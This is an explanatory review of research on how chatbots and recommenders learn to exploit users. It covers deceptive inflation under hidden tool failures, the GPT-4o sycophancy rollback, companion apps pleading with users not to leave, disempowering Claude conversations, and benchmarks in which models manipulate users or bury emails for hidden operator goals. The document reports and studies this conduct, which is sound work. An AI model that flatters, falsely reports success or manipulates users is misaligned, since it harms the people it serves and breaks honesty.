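Annotators have an advantage over users because the model usually knows nothing about them. It can learn tricks that work on annotators in general, but not ones tailored to a particular person. Williams and colleagues note that annotators who chat with the model themselves are an exception, because their messages give clues about them.

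### Raters who can't see everything

A careful rater who knows exactly what she wants can still reward the wrong behaviour if part of it is hidden from her. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this mathematically. Let *J* be the true average value of a policy to the rater and *J*_obs the value she believes it has, given what she can see. She sometimes overestimates an outcome, by *E⁺* on average, and sometimes underestimates one, by *E⁻* on average. So

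J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

Training a model on a user's ratings maximises *J*_obs, the quality of the model's behaviour as the user judges it. Training can raise *J*_obs by improving the true quality, *J*, as intended. It can also do so by increasing *E⁺*, the amount by which the user overestimates quality, or by reducing *E⁻*, the amount by which the user underestimates it.

An invented example shows both undesirable routes. A booking assistant uses a tool that fails 20% of the time. A booking is worth 10 to the customer, an honest report of failure is worth 0, and a false claim of success is worth −5, because she turns up without a ticket. She can't see the tool, so when she reads that a booking has succeeded, she has slight doubts and values it at 9. The assistant can remove her doubts by attaching a long record of everything it did, but she loses 0.5 each time she reads one.

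| Policy | True value *J* | Overestimate *E⁺* | Underestimate *E⁻* | Apparent value *J*_obs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and brief | 8.0 | 0 | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| Honest with a long record | 7.5 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Always claims success | 7.0 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 9.0 |

The honest and brief policy is the best for the customer but looks the worst. Always claiming success is *deceptive inflation*, in which a policy looks better than another while causing more overestimation. The long record is *overjustification*, in which the assistant corrects the customer's underestimate but does her more harm than the correction does her good.

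Suppose training on such ratings selects a policy that isn't truly the best, and the truly best policy doesn't get the best ratings. Lang and colleagues prove that the selected policy must then show at least one of these faults compared with the truly best one. This follows from the equation, because the selected policy has a higher *J*_obs but a lower *J*, so its *E⁺* must be higher, its *E⁻* lower, or both.

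This doesn't depend on gullibility or any other weakness in the customer, and learning more about her wouldn't remove it. Letting her see the tool's errors would remove the deceptive inflation in this example, but people use assistants partly to avoid checking every step.

### How far simulated users can be trusted

The most obvious objection to Williams and colleagues' experiments is that the researchers told their simulated users what to reward. For gameable users with a spending problem, the rater's instructions stated that the user would like the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend, so it isn't surprising that the model learned to do it. Real people are less consistent, and might enjoy the encouragement one evening, give it a thumbs-down the next morning, or never rate anything.

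The researchers acknowledge that the settings were artificial in other ways. The booking tool never worked, and harmful acts in the advice setting reliably led to better ratings later. The raters were also language models, so a trained model may have learned phrases that appeal to Llama-3-8B-Instruct but not to people. The ratings could therefore overstate how well its tactics would work on people.

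Williams and colleagues reply that their argument needs only a small minority of real users to resemble the simulated ones. They think it plausible that some do, because people like validation, often rate an answer before its consequences appear, and can't see everything a chatbot does. Some users might also reward harmful behaviour deliberately. Repeatedly releasing such models to real people, they add, would be very expensive and perhaps unethical. They also point out that Wen and colleagues found similar effects with human evaluators in lower-stakes tasks. They regard those effects as a conservative estimate, because users should be easier to game than annotators the model knows nothing about.

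The reply is convincing about what can happen, but less so about how often it does. The 2% result shows that a model can learn to target a small group if its members give consistent ratings and share a clear marker. If real gameable users are as rare but harder to recognise, or rate answers less consistently, the model might never learn to separate them from the rest. The researchers say that measuring how common the behaviour is would require experiments in real use. The evidence from human evaluators doesn't show how common it is either, because it concerns wrong answers that people failed to detect, not the targeting of vulnerable individuals.

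The training method seems to matter less, since a simpler one that learned only from the best-rated conversations gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably. Harmful behaviour also increased in three versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to one model or to the smallest ones.

It is not yet known whether the results hold for the much more capable models of 2026. Their safety training may be harder to undo, but they may also be better at recognising which users are gameable. Later evidence is indirect and mixed. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the chatbot too sycophantic, so the general problem does reach deployed products. But Jain and colleagues found that GPT 5.1 did not become significantly more sycophantic when it had a student's profile. Neither case tests whether training on users' ratings teaches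 a model to single out a vulnerable minority. Researchers have since begun to measure manipulation aimed at users' vulnerabilities, as in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026).

A company that trains on thumbs-ups could investigate without exposing anyone to a new model. It could take conversations in which users asked for help with a harmful habit, change only the stored traits, and compare the model's answers before and after training. The colour experiment suggests that it should also vary traits that look harmless.

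## What has been observed in deployed products

In April 2025, OpenAI began using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a new way to train ChatGPT, and within days it withdrew the resulting model for being too eager to please. The company blames the ratings at least in part, so the product seems to have learned the behaviour from its users' reactions. Other products manipulate people because an employee designed them to. In several other cases, researchers can observe such behaviour from outside but can't tell whether the product learned it or someone designed it.

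### The GPT-4o update

ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates such a model. OpenAI first trains the model on a broad set of ideal answers, then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

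An example with invented numbers shows how such changes can add up. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings make up 20% of the reward and the primary signal makes up the rest, the honest answer gets 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74 and the flattering one gets 0.66, so training favours honesty. Adding a different signal with the same weight and scores as the ratings would give the same result, so a developer who tested either change alone would see no problem. With both changes, the primary signal's share drops to 60%, the honest answer gets 0.68 and the flattering one gets 0.72, so training favours flattery.

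According to OpenAI, the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them towards impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, as well as complimenting them.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company knew the model wasn't behaving as it should. That night it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

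The update had passed several checks before release. The automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of those OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. The safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do with the model. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, though sycophancy wasn't on their list of things to look for. OpenAI also tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The company decided to launch because of their reactions, and it now says that decision was wrong.

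The trial with users was badly suited to catching this problem. It recorded thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, which of two answers people preferred, and how much they used the model. Training had just optimized for much the same reactions, and a model that has learned to get thumbs-ups will also get them in a trial. The testers' vague unease was the only check that didn't depend on users being pleased, and OpenAI overruled it.

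Afterwards the company said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat bad behaviour, such as deception, as a reason to block a launch even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions and sometimes to let volunteers try a model before launch. It acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier.

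OpenAI's first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That should help if people tire of flattery, but it could also reward the model for making people dependent on its approval.

OpenAI had the training records, and its explanation that user ratings contributed to the shift agrees with the simulated-feedback experiments. Still, it calls this an "early assessment" and says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Several things changed at once, and OpenAI doesn't report in either post that it repeated the training without the new signal, which would have isolated that signal's effect. It also doesn't say whether the model treated some users worse than others. It saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The episode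 therefore supports the claim that training on ratings can make a chatbot flatter people in general, but provides little evidence about whether the chatbot singles out those who are easiest to please.

### What Twitter showed people and what they wanted to see

Recommenders have learned from users' reactions for much longer than chatbots have. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Twitter's ranking algorithm was giving people what they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for each person, and covered the page so that the person couldn't read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered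 questions about both sets of tweets, mixed in random order.

The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement. In April 2023 it predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and whether someone would stay on a tweet for at least two minutes. The table shows how the tweets it chose differed from the most recent tweets. The differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how much the most recent tweets vary.

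| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility to the other political side | not applicable | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | not applicable | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The last row bears most directly on whether the algorithm exploited its users. Twitter's randomised tests had shown that people spend more time on the site with this ranking than with a chronological feed, so the system did better on its own objective. With political tweets, it did so by choosing ones that people said they wanted less. That fits the definition of exploitation fairly well, if what someone says about a tweet reflects her own standards. Over all tweets, however, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, so the same system served them with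 one part of the feed while exploiting them with another.

Readers shown the ranking felt happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected more happiness and less of the other three emotions, because platforms test their algorithms on whether people come back. Apparently a feed can keep people on a site without making them feel better.

The researchers then re-sorted each person's roughly twenty tweets by whether they wanted to see more like them, and took the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, mostly because it removed tweets by the other political side and hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The tweets people say they want apparently include a fair amount of abuse aimed at their opponents. However, half of the twenty tweets were chosen for engagement,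 so the pool may not have contained many civil ones from the other side.

The researchers compared each feed with tweets from accounts the person already followed, so they could separate the algorithm's influence from the person's own choices. The comparison isn't perfect, because people tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them. Without such a comparison, however, it is easy to blame an algorithm for what people sought out themselves. Milli and colleagues cite the once common claim that YouTube's recommendations led viewers step by step to extreme political channels. Later studies found that viewers often reached those channels through subscriptions and links from other sites.

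Guess and colleagues (2023) ran a large field experiment on the ranking algorithms of Facebook and Instagram and found no significant effect on how much users disliked the other political side, over periods of up to three months. This can be true alongside the apparently contrary result from Milli and colleagues, who asked people how they felt immediately after reading a tweet. Guess and colleagues measured general attitudes weeks later, and most irritation with a tweet probably doesn't last that long. Neither study could detect the effect of ranking on what people write. If angry posts reach more readers, authors have a reason to write more of them, and the chronological feed used for comparison gets angrier too.

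Twitter's engineers chose to rank tweets by predicted engagement, but the comparison with a chronological feed suggests that the system learned from users' reactions to rank angry political tweets higher.

### A pop-up that somebody wrote

Character.ai, a site where people chat with invented characters, asks users who try to delete their accounts whether they are sure and warns that they will lose "the love we shared…and the memories we have together". UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports this example from a University of British Columbia study. The message appears automatically at a fixed point in the deletion process, so it belongs with the designed cases, much like a subscription that is hard to cancel.

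One study examined 334 Reddit posts by people who said they were addicted to a chatbot or feared they might be. The researchers compared the posts with six components of behavioural addiction, such as conflict and relapse, and found three main patterns: fantasy and role play, emotional attachment, and endless rounds of questions and answers. Some people couldn't stop thinking about the chatbot or became anxious when they tried to quit. One kept deleting and reinstalling the app. Because the researchers chose posts about addiction, the study describes what the problem is like for people who have it but can't show how common it is. Chatbot addiction isn't currently a clinical diagnosis.

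Dongwook Yoon, the study's senior author, says that deliberate design decisions by some companies are contributing to the problem. The pop-up is evidence for this. The study also lists chatbots' agreeableness as a factor, which is harder to attribute to anyone's decision because GPT-4o became more agreeable in a way that OpenAI says it didn't intend. Loneliness was another factor. Building relationships with other people helped most for those who had become attached to a chatbot.

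Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, searched research on manipulative design in older technologies and found 37 patterns that could apply to chatbots. These include disguised data collection, false claims to be a therapist, prolonging a conversation, simulated vulnerability and pressure to buy. The report explains how each pattern might appear and gives some examples, but it doesn't measure how common any of them is.

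In older software, Joshi and colleagues point out, dark patterns generally result from explicit choices, such as where to put a button. A chatbot's words come from a statistical model, so it may produce manipulative messages even if no designer meant to deceive anyone, and may keep producing them after the company has tried to stop it. They still argue that design choices often underlie the manipulation, because some platforms are more manipulative than others. This seems right if "design" includes the choice of training data and reward signals. But one company's chatbots could be clingier than another's because the company wanted them to be, or because something it trained on happened to make them so.

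### Companion apps that object to goodbyes

Platforms can differ greatly. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. These apps offer friendship, romance or emotional support, and most earn more when people use them for longer.

In records of real users' conversations with three chatbots, only 12% to 23% of conversations included a farewell, though the share passed half in some of the longest ones. To get enough cases, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user. It exchanged four messages with the app, then sent a farewell from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, and two people judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

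| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five is 37.4%. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot. Others pressed the user to answer a question, hinted at something worth staying for, or described physically holding the user back. A few ignored the goodbye. The replies that described physical restraint are harder to defend than the others, but the count probably includes some harmless replies, since a friend might also say "You're leaving already?" and mean nothing by it.

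These tactics require hardly any user modelling. The researchers used new accounts or fresh conversations, so the apps had only four messages to learn from. The apps mainly needed to detect when a user was saying goodbye.

### How people respond, and whether they notice

To find out whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues built a companion chatbot and had 1,161 people talk to it for 15 minutes. Each participant then sent a farewell and received either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies based on the audit. They could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange ending with one of these replies (the neutral one slightly reworded) and rated, on a 100-point scale, how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

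| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average seconds stayed | Average messages sent | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

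All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one. The researchers read 250 of the conversations where the participant wrote back. In three quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and in over 40% they were polite about it. One person told the chatbot that it had been "more than enough".

Hinting that the chatbot had one more thing to say was the most effective tactic. In another experiment with 1,160 people, it worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation. It made people more curious about what the chatbot would say, but they didn't expect to enjoy the rest of the conversation any more than people who got a neutral goodbye.

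In one respect, these experiments overstate how far the chatbots went against what people wanted. Participants said goodbye because the instructions told them to, so some may have been happy to go on talking. They were also paid to take part and didn't know the chatbot. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might find its pleas much harder to refuse, or might have learned to ignore them.

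Participants who read the exchanges rated all five manipulative replies as more manipulative than the neutral one. People therefore did notice the hint when asked, although De Freitas and colleagues suggest that it escapes detection. The hint had no significant effect on whether they intended to quit, warn others or blame the company, whereas the needy and coercive replies made all of these more likely. A company that watched both usage and complaints would therefore tend to keep the hint and drop the coercive reply, whether or not it thought of either as manipulation.

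Participants in this experiment were also asked to judge a short exchange and had nothing else to do, so they were probably more alert than someone in the middle of a conversation. But some people in the earlier, live experiment noticed without any prompting. One posted a screenshot of the chatbot's farewell on Reddit, where others called theirs "clingy" and "possessive" and compared it to a former partner.

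### Harm in ordinary conversations

Tests of this kind show what an app does in situations researchers have chosen, but not how often real users have problems. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for such problems in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. Language models read the conversations so that no person saw them, and the researchers worked from summaries of groups of similar conversations.

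They looked for conversations that might *disempower* someone by leading them to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really theirs, or act in ways that don't fit their values. They could rarely tell from a transcript what a person values, so they mostly measured the potential for these harms and graded it as mild, moderate or severe. For example, the potential for false beliefs is severe if Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot, and the potential for actions that don't fit someone's values is severe if the person hands over many decisions in different parts of life.

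Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential for false beliefs, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe potential of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

A smaller number of conversations showed signs of actual harm. In 0.048%, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of them. In 0.018%, users had acted in ways that didn't fit their values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then came back to say they regretted it. These figures are probably too low, because most people who regret following a chatbot's advice have no reason to return and tell it.

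The measured rates may be too high or too low. The grading model came within one level of a human's grade on a four-level scale over 95% of the time, but this counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. Because severe cases are rare, even a small error rate matters. If the model wrongly marked one ordinary conversation in 5,000 as severe (an invented figure), about 300 of the roughly 1,140 severe cases it found would be false. Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture, not precise rates.

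Most of the false beliefs started with users, and Claude rarely invented one outright. Usually, a user looked for confirmation of a suspicion, Claude emphatically confirmed it, and the user built further suspicions on it. In some of the worst conversations, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that someone was stalking the user.

### How users rated those conversations

The researchers also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms. This is the best evidence so far that real users sometimes reward a chatbot for harmful answers, as the simulated users in Williams and colleagues' experiments did.

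The ratings differed according to whether users could see the harm. Users rated conversations above average when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and well below average when they had acted against their values, largely because the signs of that second harm include regret. Someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy doesn't know anything went wrong, so she gives the chatbot a thumbs-up, and training on her rating would reinforce the answer that misled her.

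But the ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious answer. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. Someone who confides in a chatbot about her marriage may be more grateful for any reply than someone whose code won't run. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

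High ratings would have caused the behaviour only if Anthropic's training rewarded it. The researchers tested this with a *preference model*, a program that learns from human judgements to score answers and then supplies rewards in training. Theirs was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer 360 prompts, written to invite disempowering replies, 32 times each. They then used the preference model to pick the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger sets of these answers. As the sets grew, the share of disempowering answers among the picks would rise if the model scored them above the others, and fall towards zero if it scored them below.

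The share of disempowering answers barely changed. On these prompts, the preference model did not noticeably push Claude towards such answers, as raw ratings might have done, or away from them. The prompts were artificial, and a preference model is only one part of training. Still, the test bears directly on what causes these answers, and only someone with access to the preference model could run it.

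Even with such access, the researchers couldn't explain a trend in their data. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 shortly before, but the rise took several months, much longer than a new model takes to replace an old one. Users may also have grown more willing to confide in a chatbot, or the people giving ratings may have changed.

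A change in the mix of complaints could also explain some of the rise. Suppose that out of 1,000 rated conversations, 20 are harmful and 300 are complaints about broken code (invented numbers). If a better model stops breaking code and those 300 people no longer submit ratings, the harmful share rises from 2% to 2.9%, although the number of harmful conversations is unchanged. A shift towards riskier subjects explains only part of the trend, since the share also rose within those subjects. Sharma and colleagues think several causes were probably at work, and the case remains undetermined.

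### What outsiders can't determine

The origin of the companion apps' manipulative replies is also undetermined, and in this case the researchers had no access to the companies' records. De Freitas and colleagues list it as an open question, though in places they write as if the apps' makers had designed the replies, partly because Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. Treating the question as open is more defensible, because Flourish could differ from the other apps in its instructions, underlying model, training data or users.

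Suppose a companion app answers a goodbye with "Please don't leave, I need you!" The app could have come to produce that reply in at least four ways, and confirming each one would require a different record.

| Possible origin | What would confirm it |
|---|---|
| An employee told the chatbot to keep people talking | The instructions the app gives its model |
| Training rewarded long conversations | The reward signals, and a version of the model from before that training |
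| The underlying model learned it from stories and role play | Replies from the same model without the app's instructions or further training |
| Somebody wrote the character as possessive | The description of the character |

The last possibility deserves more attention. PolyBuzz and Character.ai offer millions of characters, many of them created by users. The researchers picked popular characters at random on these two apps and Talkie. Some of those characters may cling to users because a user wrote them that way. Users' reactions could still have played a part, because characters that keep people talking may become popular and then be shown to more people. In that case, the app would have come to manipulate its users through selection, even if no model had been trained on their behaviour.

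Outsiders can narrow down why a chatbot tries to stop users leaving. They could send it the same goodbye messages every month and see whether the replies change suddenly when the company releases a new version, or create a mild-mannered character and see whether it also tries to stop them leaving. A sudden change would show that the company had altered something, but not what, because one release can combine new instructions, new training data and new reward signals. In the GPT-4o episode, anyone could see that ChatGPT had started to flatter people, but only OpenAI could disclose that it had added a reward signal based on users' ratings.

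Outsiders depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. Greene-Sanders (2026) observes in *AI Chatbots as Companions*, a report for the US Congress, that much of what is known about how people interact with companion chatbots comes from short-term studies or company disclosures. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published findings that reflect badly on their own products, which makes their accounts more credible. But outsiders could not tell a company that found the same problems and didn't publish them from one that never checked.

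Outsiders also have difficulty telling what a company knew. A team might reward long conversations, notice that the chatbot has started pleading with people, and leave the behavior unchanged because usage is up. The training records would look the same if nobody had noticed. To tell these cases apart, an investigator would need the complaints the team received, the transcripts it read, the results of its user trials, and the dates it saw them.

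## How exploitation can be detected and prevented

Complaints and transcripts can show what a company knew about its chatbot. To show that the chatbot exploits people, an investigator must also establish that it leaves them worse off than an alternative would.

### Worse off than under which alternative?

A man has watched videos on the same app every evening for a year, and he now considers three evenings a week well spent. The table gives invented figures for how many he would consider well spent under various alternatives.

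| Alternative | Evenings well spent | By this comparison, the app leaves him |
|---|---|---|
| His life before he had the app | 4.0 | Worse off |
| The same year without any video app | 3.5 | Worse off |
| The app with a chronological feed | 3.2 | Slightly worse off |
| A competitor's app | 2.5 | Better off |
| The app with a random feed | 2.0 | Better off |

If we use the first comparison, we blame the app for half an evening that he lost because a friend moved away. The other comparisons answer different questions, so the company can cite the one with its competitor and a critic can cite the one with the year without videos, and neither has the facts wrong. Choosing between them involves a value judgement. In their 2023 paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues ask what to do if users would have become more polarised without the recommender. Measured against that baseline, a feed that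 kept them moderate would count as having shifted them.

The definition of exploitation suggests a narrower comparison, between the product and a version of it that doesn't act on the regularity in question. Suppose the app has learned that this man seldom stops once a new episode starts after 11 p.m., so it starts one automatically. The company could switch off late autoplay for a random half of the viewers like him and ask both halves about their evenings. If the viewers with autoplay watch more but report 3.0 good evenings, compared with 3.6 for those without it, the app gains from his habit at his expense. This experiment would miss any harm that both versions cause, and usually only the company can run it.

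Users can also set the standard in advance. Carroll and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask people how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month. If someone says five hours but spends twenty, she has a complaint that doesn't depend on how she would have developed without the platform. But Meta may earn more from the twenty hours, which gives it a reason not to ask. Years of using Facebook may also have already influenced her answer.

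### The same request from different users

Some systems exploit certain users and treat the rest well. A tester can look for this by sending the same request from different users and comparing the answers, as Williams and colleagues did when they changed only Mateo's character traits. A careful version has five steps:

1. Choose requests to which some answers would clearly harm the user, such as a request for approval to gamble.
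2. Write profiles that differ in one trait and are otherwise identical.
3. Collect many answers for each profile, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next.
4. Have someone who can't see the profiles grade the answers.
5. Check any difference on new requests, and convey the trait in another way, for example through writing style instead of an outright statement.

The third step can require many answers. If a model gives harmful answers to 1% of ordinary users and 5% of dependent ones (invented figures), a tester needs about 280 answers per profile for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The fifth step guards against false alarms, since someone who tests 50 traits at that level should expect two or three to appear to matter by chance.

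A difference between answers isn't always a fault, so the tester has to judge whether a fully informed user would endorse the difference. The test also can't find exploitation that affects everyone equally. The booking model hid its tool's errors from all its users, so comparing its answers across users would not have exposed the problem, but comparing them with the tool's records would have.

Outside researchers can run such tests on a recommender by creating accounts with different habits, but they can rarely inspect its internal workings. By 2023 Twitter had published parts of its algorithm but not the trained models' weights, which Carroll and colleagues consider most important for auditing manipulation.

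### A benchmark of manipulation over several turns

Some manipulation takes several exchanges, as when a chatbot first wins someone's trust and later relies on it. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests models in 1,000 scenarios, with 200 in each of five areas: emotional support, decisions where the rules are unclear, controversial social issues, shopping and life planning. One example used to generate the scenarios concerns a man close to retirement who has pension savings to invest, can't accept any loss, and is torn between bank deposits and products with higher but uncertain returns.

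In each four-turn conversation, the tested model plays the assistant and GPT-4o plays the user. The assistant writes its thoughts and then its reply, and the user sees only the reply. GPT-4o also judges the conversation, reading both the thoughts and the replies. It gives a score from 0 to 10 on each of 15 tactics, such as fabrication, false urgency and emotional blackmail, for a maximum total of 150. It also rates, from 0 to 1, how well the user kept an independent judgement.

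The test covered thirteen models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V3.2 had average manipulation scores above 30, significantly higher than any of the other nine. These four were also among the five most capable models in a public ranking that included twelve of the thirteen. The fifth, GPT-5.4, had a lower manipulation score, so a capable model doesn't necessarily have a high score. The most common tactics were excessive empathy or flattery, appearing to share the user's goals while pursuing others, and posing as neutral. The judge never found a model flatly denying facts the user had described, or defending an error after the user had pointed it out.

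These scores mostly measure how a model pursues a goal that someone else has given it, not how often it would manipulate people unprompted. Each assistant's instructions included a hidden goal, a description of the user's weaknesses, and orders to plan how to reach the goal without ever mentioning it. The judge was told that even one extra sentence of empathy could count as manipulation, and not to give a 0 lightly. A total of 30 also averages only 2 points per tactic, which the scale defines as weak. The benchmark is useful for assessing a shop's sales assistant, for example, but it doesn't measure what a model learns from users' ratings.

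Simulated users resisted less in conversations with higher manipulation scores. The correlation was −0.89 across the averages for each model in each area. But the same judge gave both scores, and the simulated users had instructions to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the assistant hit a weakness. Users resisted slightly better when assistants scored higher for posing as neutral, so the judge may have counted some real neutrality as a tactic.

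Fourteen people checked the judge by scoring 1,680 conversations from six of the models, with two people scoring each conversation. Some people's totals ranged from 0 to 120, while most of the judge's fell between 20 and 40, so Yue and colleagues rescaled everyone's scores to the same average and spread. The judge's scores then correlated with people's at 0.459. This seems to be moderate evidence at best that the judge is reliable, though Yue and colleagues call it strong. Squaring the correlation gives 0.21, so the judge's scores account for about a fifth of the variation in people's scores. The rescaling also removed the overall level, so this check can't show whether 30 points is a lot.

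Yue and colleagues varied the assistant's instructions in a further 4,000 conversations. Instructions to respect the user's autonomy lowered DeepSeek V3.2's score for encouraging dependence by 1.41 points and its score for emotional blackmail by 1.03. Instructions to steer the user or prolong the conversation raised the scores by 0.70 and 0.36. Neither kind of instruction made much difference to how well users resisted GPT-5.4. An auditor should therefore ask to see a product's instructions as well as test the model behind it.

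### Whether the scores apply to other tasks and to people

The model that ranks as least manipulative on such a benchmark may not be the least manipulative at the task a company needs it for. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) ranked six models by how much they manipulated in each of five tasks when the instructions permitted it. The average correlation between pairs of tasks was 0.055, where 1 would mean the same order in every task. The correlation between debating and selling was −0.54. With only six models, any one of these figures could easily be due to chance. But four of the ten correlations were negative, and most should have been clearly positive if some models were generally more manipulative than others.

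The factors that increased manipulation also differed between tasks. In the sales task, the model knew a product's defects and answered five factual questions from a scripted buyer. The share of false or misleading answers depended more on how bad the product was than on the model's instructions or the reward for selling. The instructions mattered more in a sixth task, where the model sorted a user's emails and its instructions included a hidden warning that messages on a certain topic, such as billing complaints, would count against its performance.

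The email task directly tests whether an assistant serves its user or its operator. An assistant that buries 40% of the important messages on the unwelcome topic and 10% of the other important messages gets a suppression score of 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. This score doesn't depend on a judge's idea of manipulation, because the correct handling of each message is known. The Claude model scored 0 in nearly every condition, even when the instructions permitted manipulation, a condition in which four of the other five models scored above 0.25.

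Counting manipulative tactics doesn't show whether they work on people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their view on a question about public policy, finance or health before and after either talking to Gemini 3 Pro or reading one-sided information cards. They could also back their view with money. In one condition the model had a hidden aim and instructions to use specific manipulative techniques, while in another it had the same aim but instructions not to deceive anyone.

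The model changed what people believed and did. However, how often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how well it succeeded, so a model that uses few of them could still do considerable harm. Results differed between subjects and countries. Success in these experiments included honest persuasion, so a change of mind alone doesn't show that the model manipulated someone.

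### Penalising predicted preference shifts

Developers can use tests like these to find exploitation that a system has already learned. They can also try to prevent it by changing what training rewards. Mixing in safety data or filtering with a judge does not change what is rewarded.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* does this for recommenders, using a user model that has learned from past behaviour how preferences change. The designers choose one or more *safe shifts*, which are ways for preferences to develop that they trust not to be a problem. The distance between the predicted development and a safe one is

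D = Σₜ E[uₜ · xₜ − uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ · xₜ]

Here *xₜ* describes the item the user chooses at time *t*, *uₜ* describes her preferences at that time, and *uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ* describes what they would have been after a safe shift. All three are lists of numbers, and multiplying *xₜ* by either list of preferences gives the item's value to her under those preferences. *D* is large if she values what she chooses much more than she would have after a safe shift.

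The paper uses two safe shifts. In one, her preferences stay as they were at the start. In the other, which it calls natural, they develop as they would have with a random feed. If *r* is the value by her current preferences, *r₀* by her initial ones and *rₙ* by her natural ones, and each distance gets a weight of one third, the penalised objective is

r − ⅓(r − r₀) − ⅓(r − rₙ) = ⅓(r + r₀ + rₙ)

The recommender therefore has to please three versions of the user equally. In a simulation with changeable users, the versions valued its choices as follows (totals differ slightly because of rounding):

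| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

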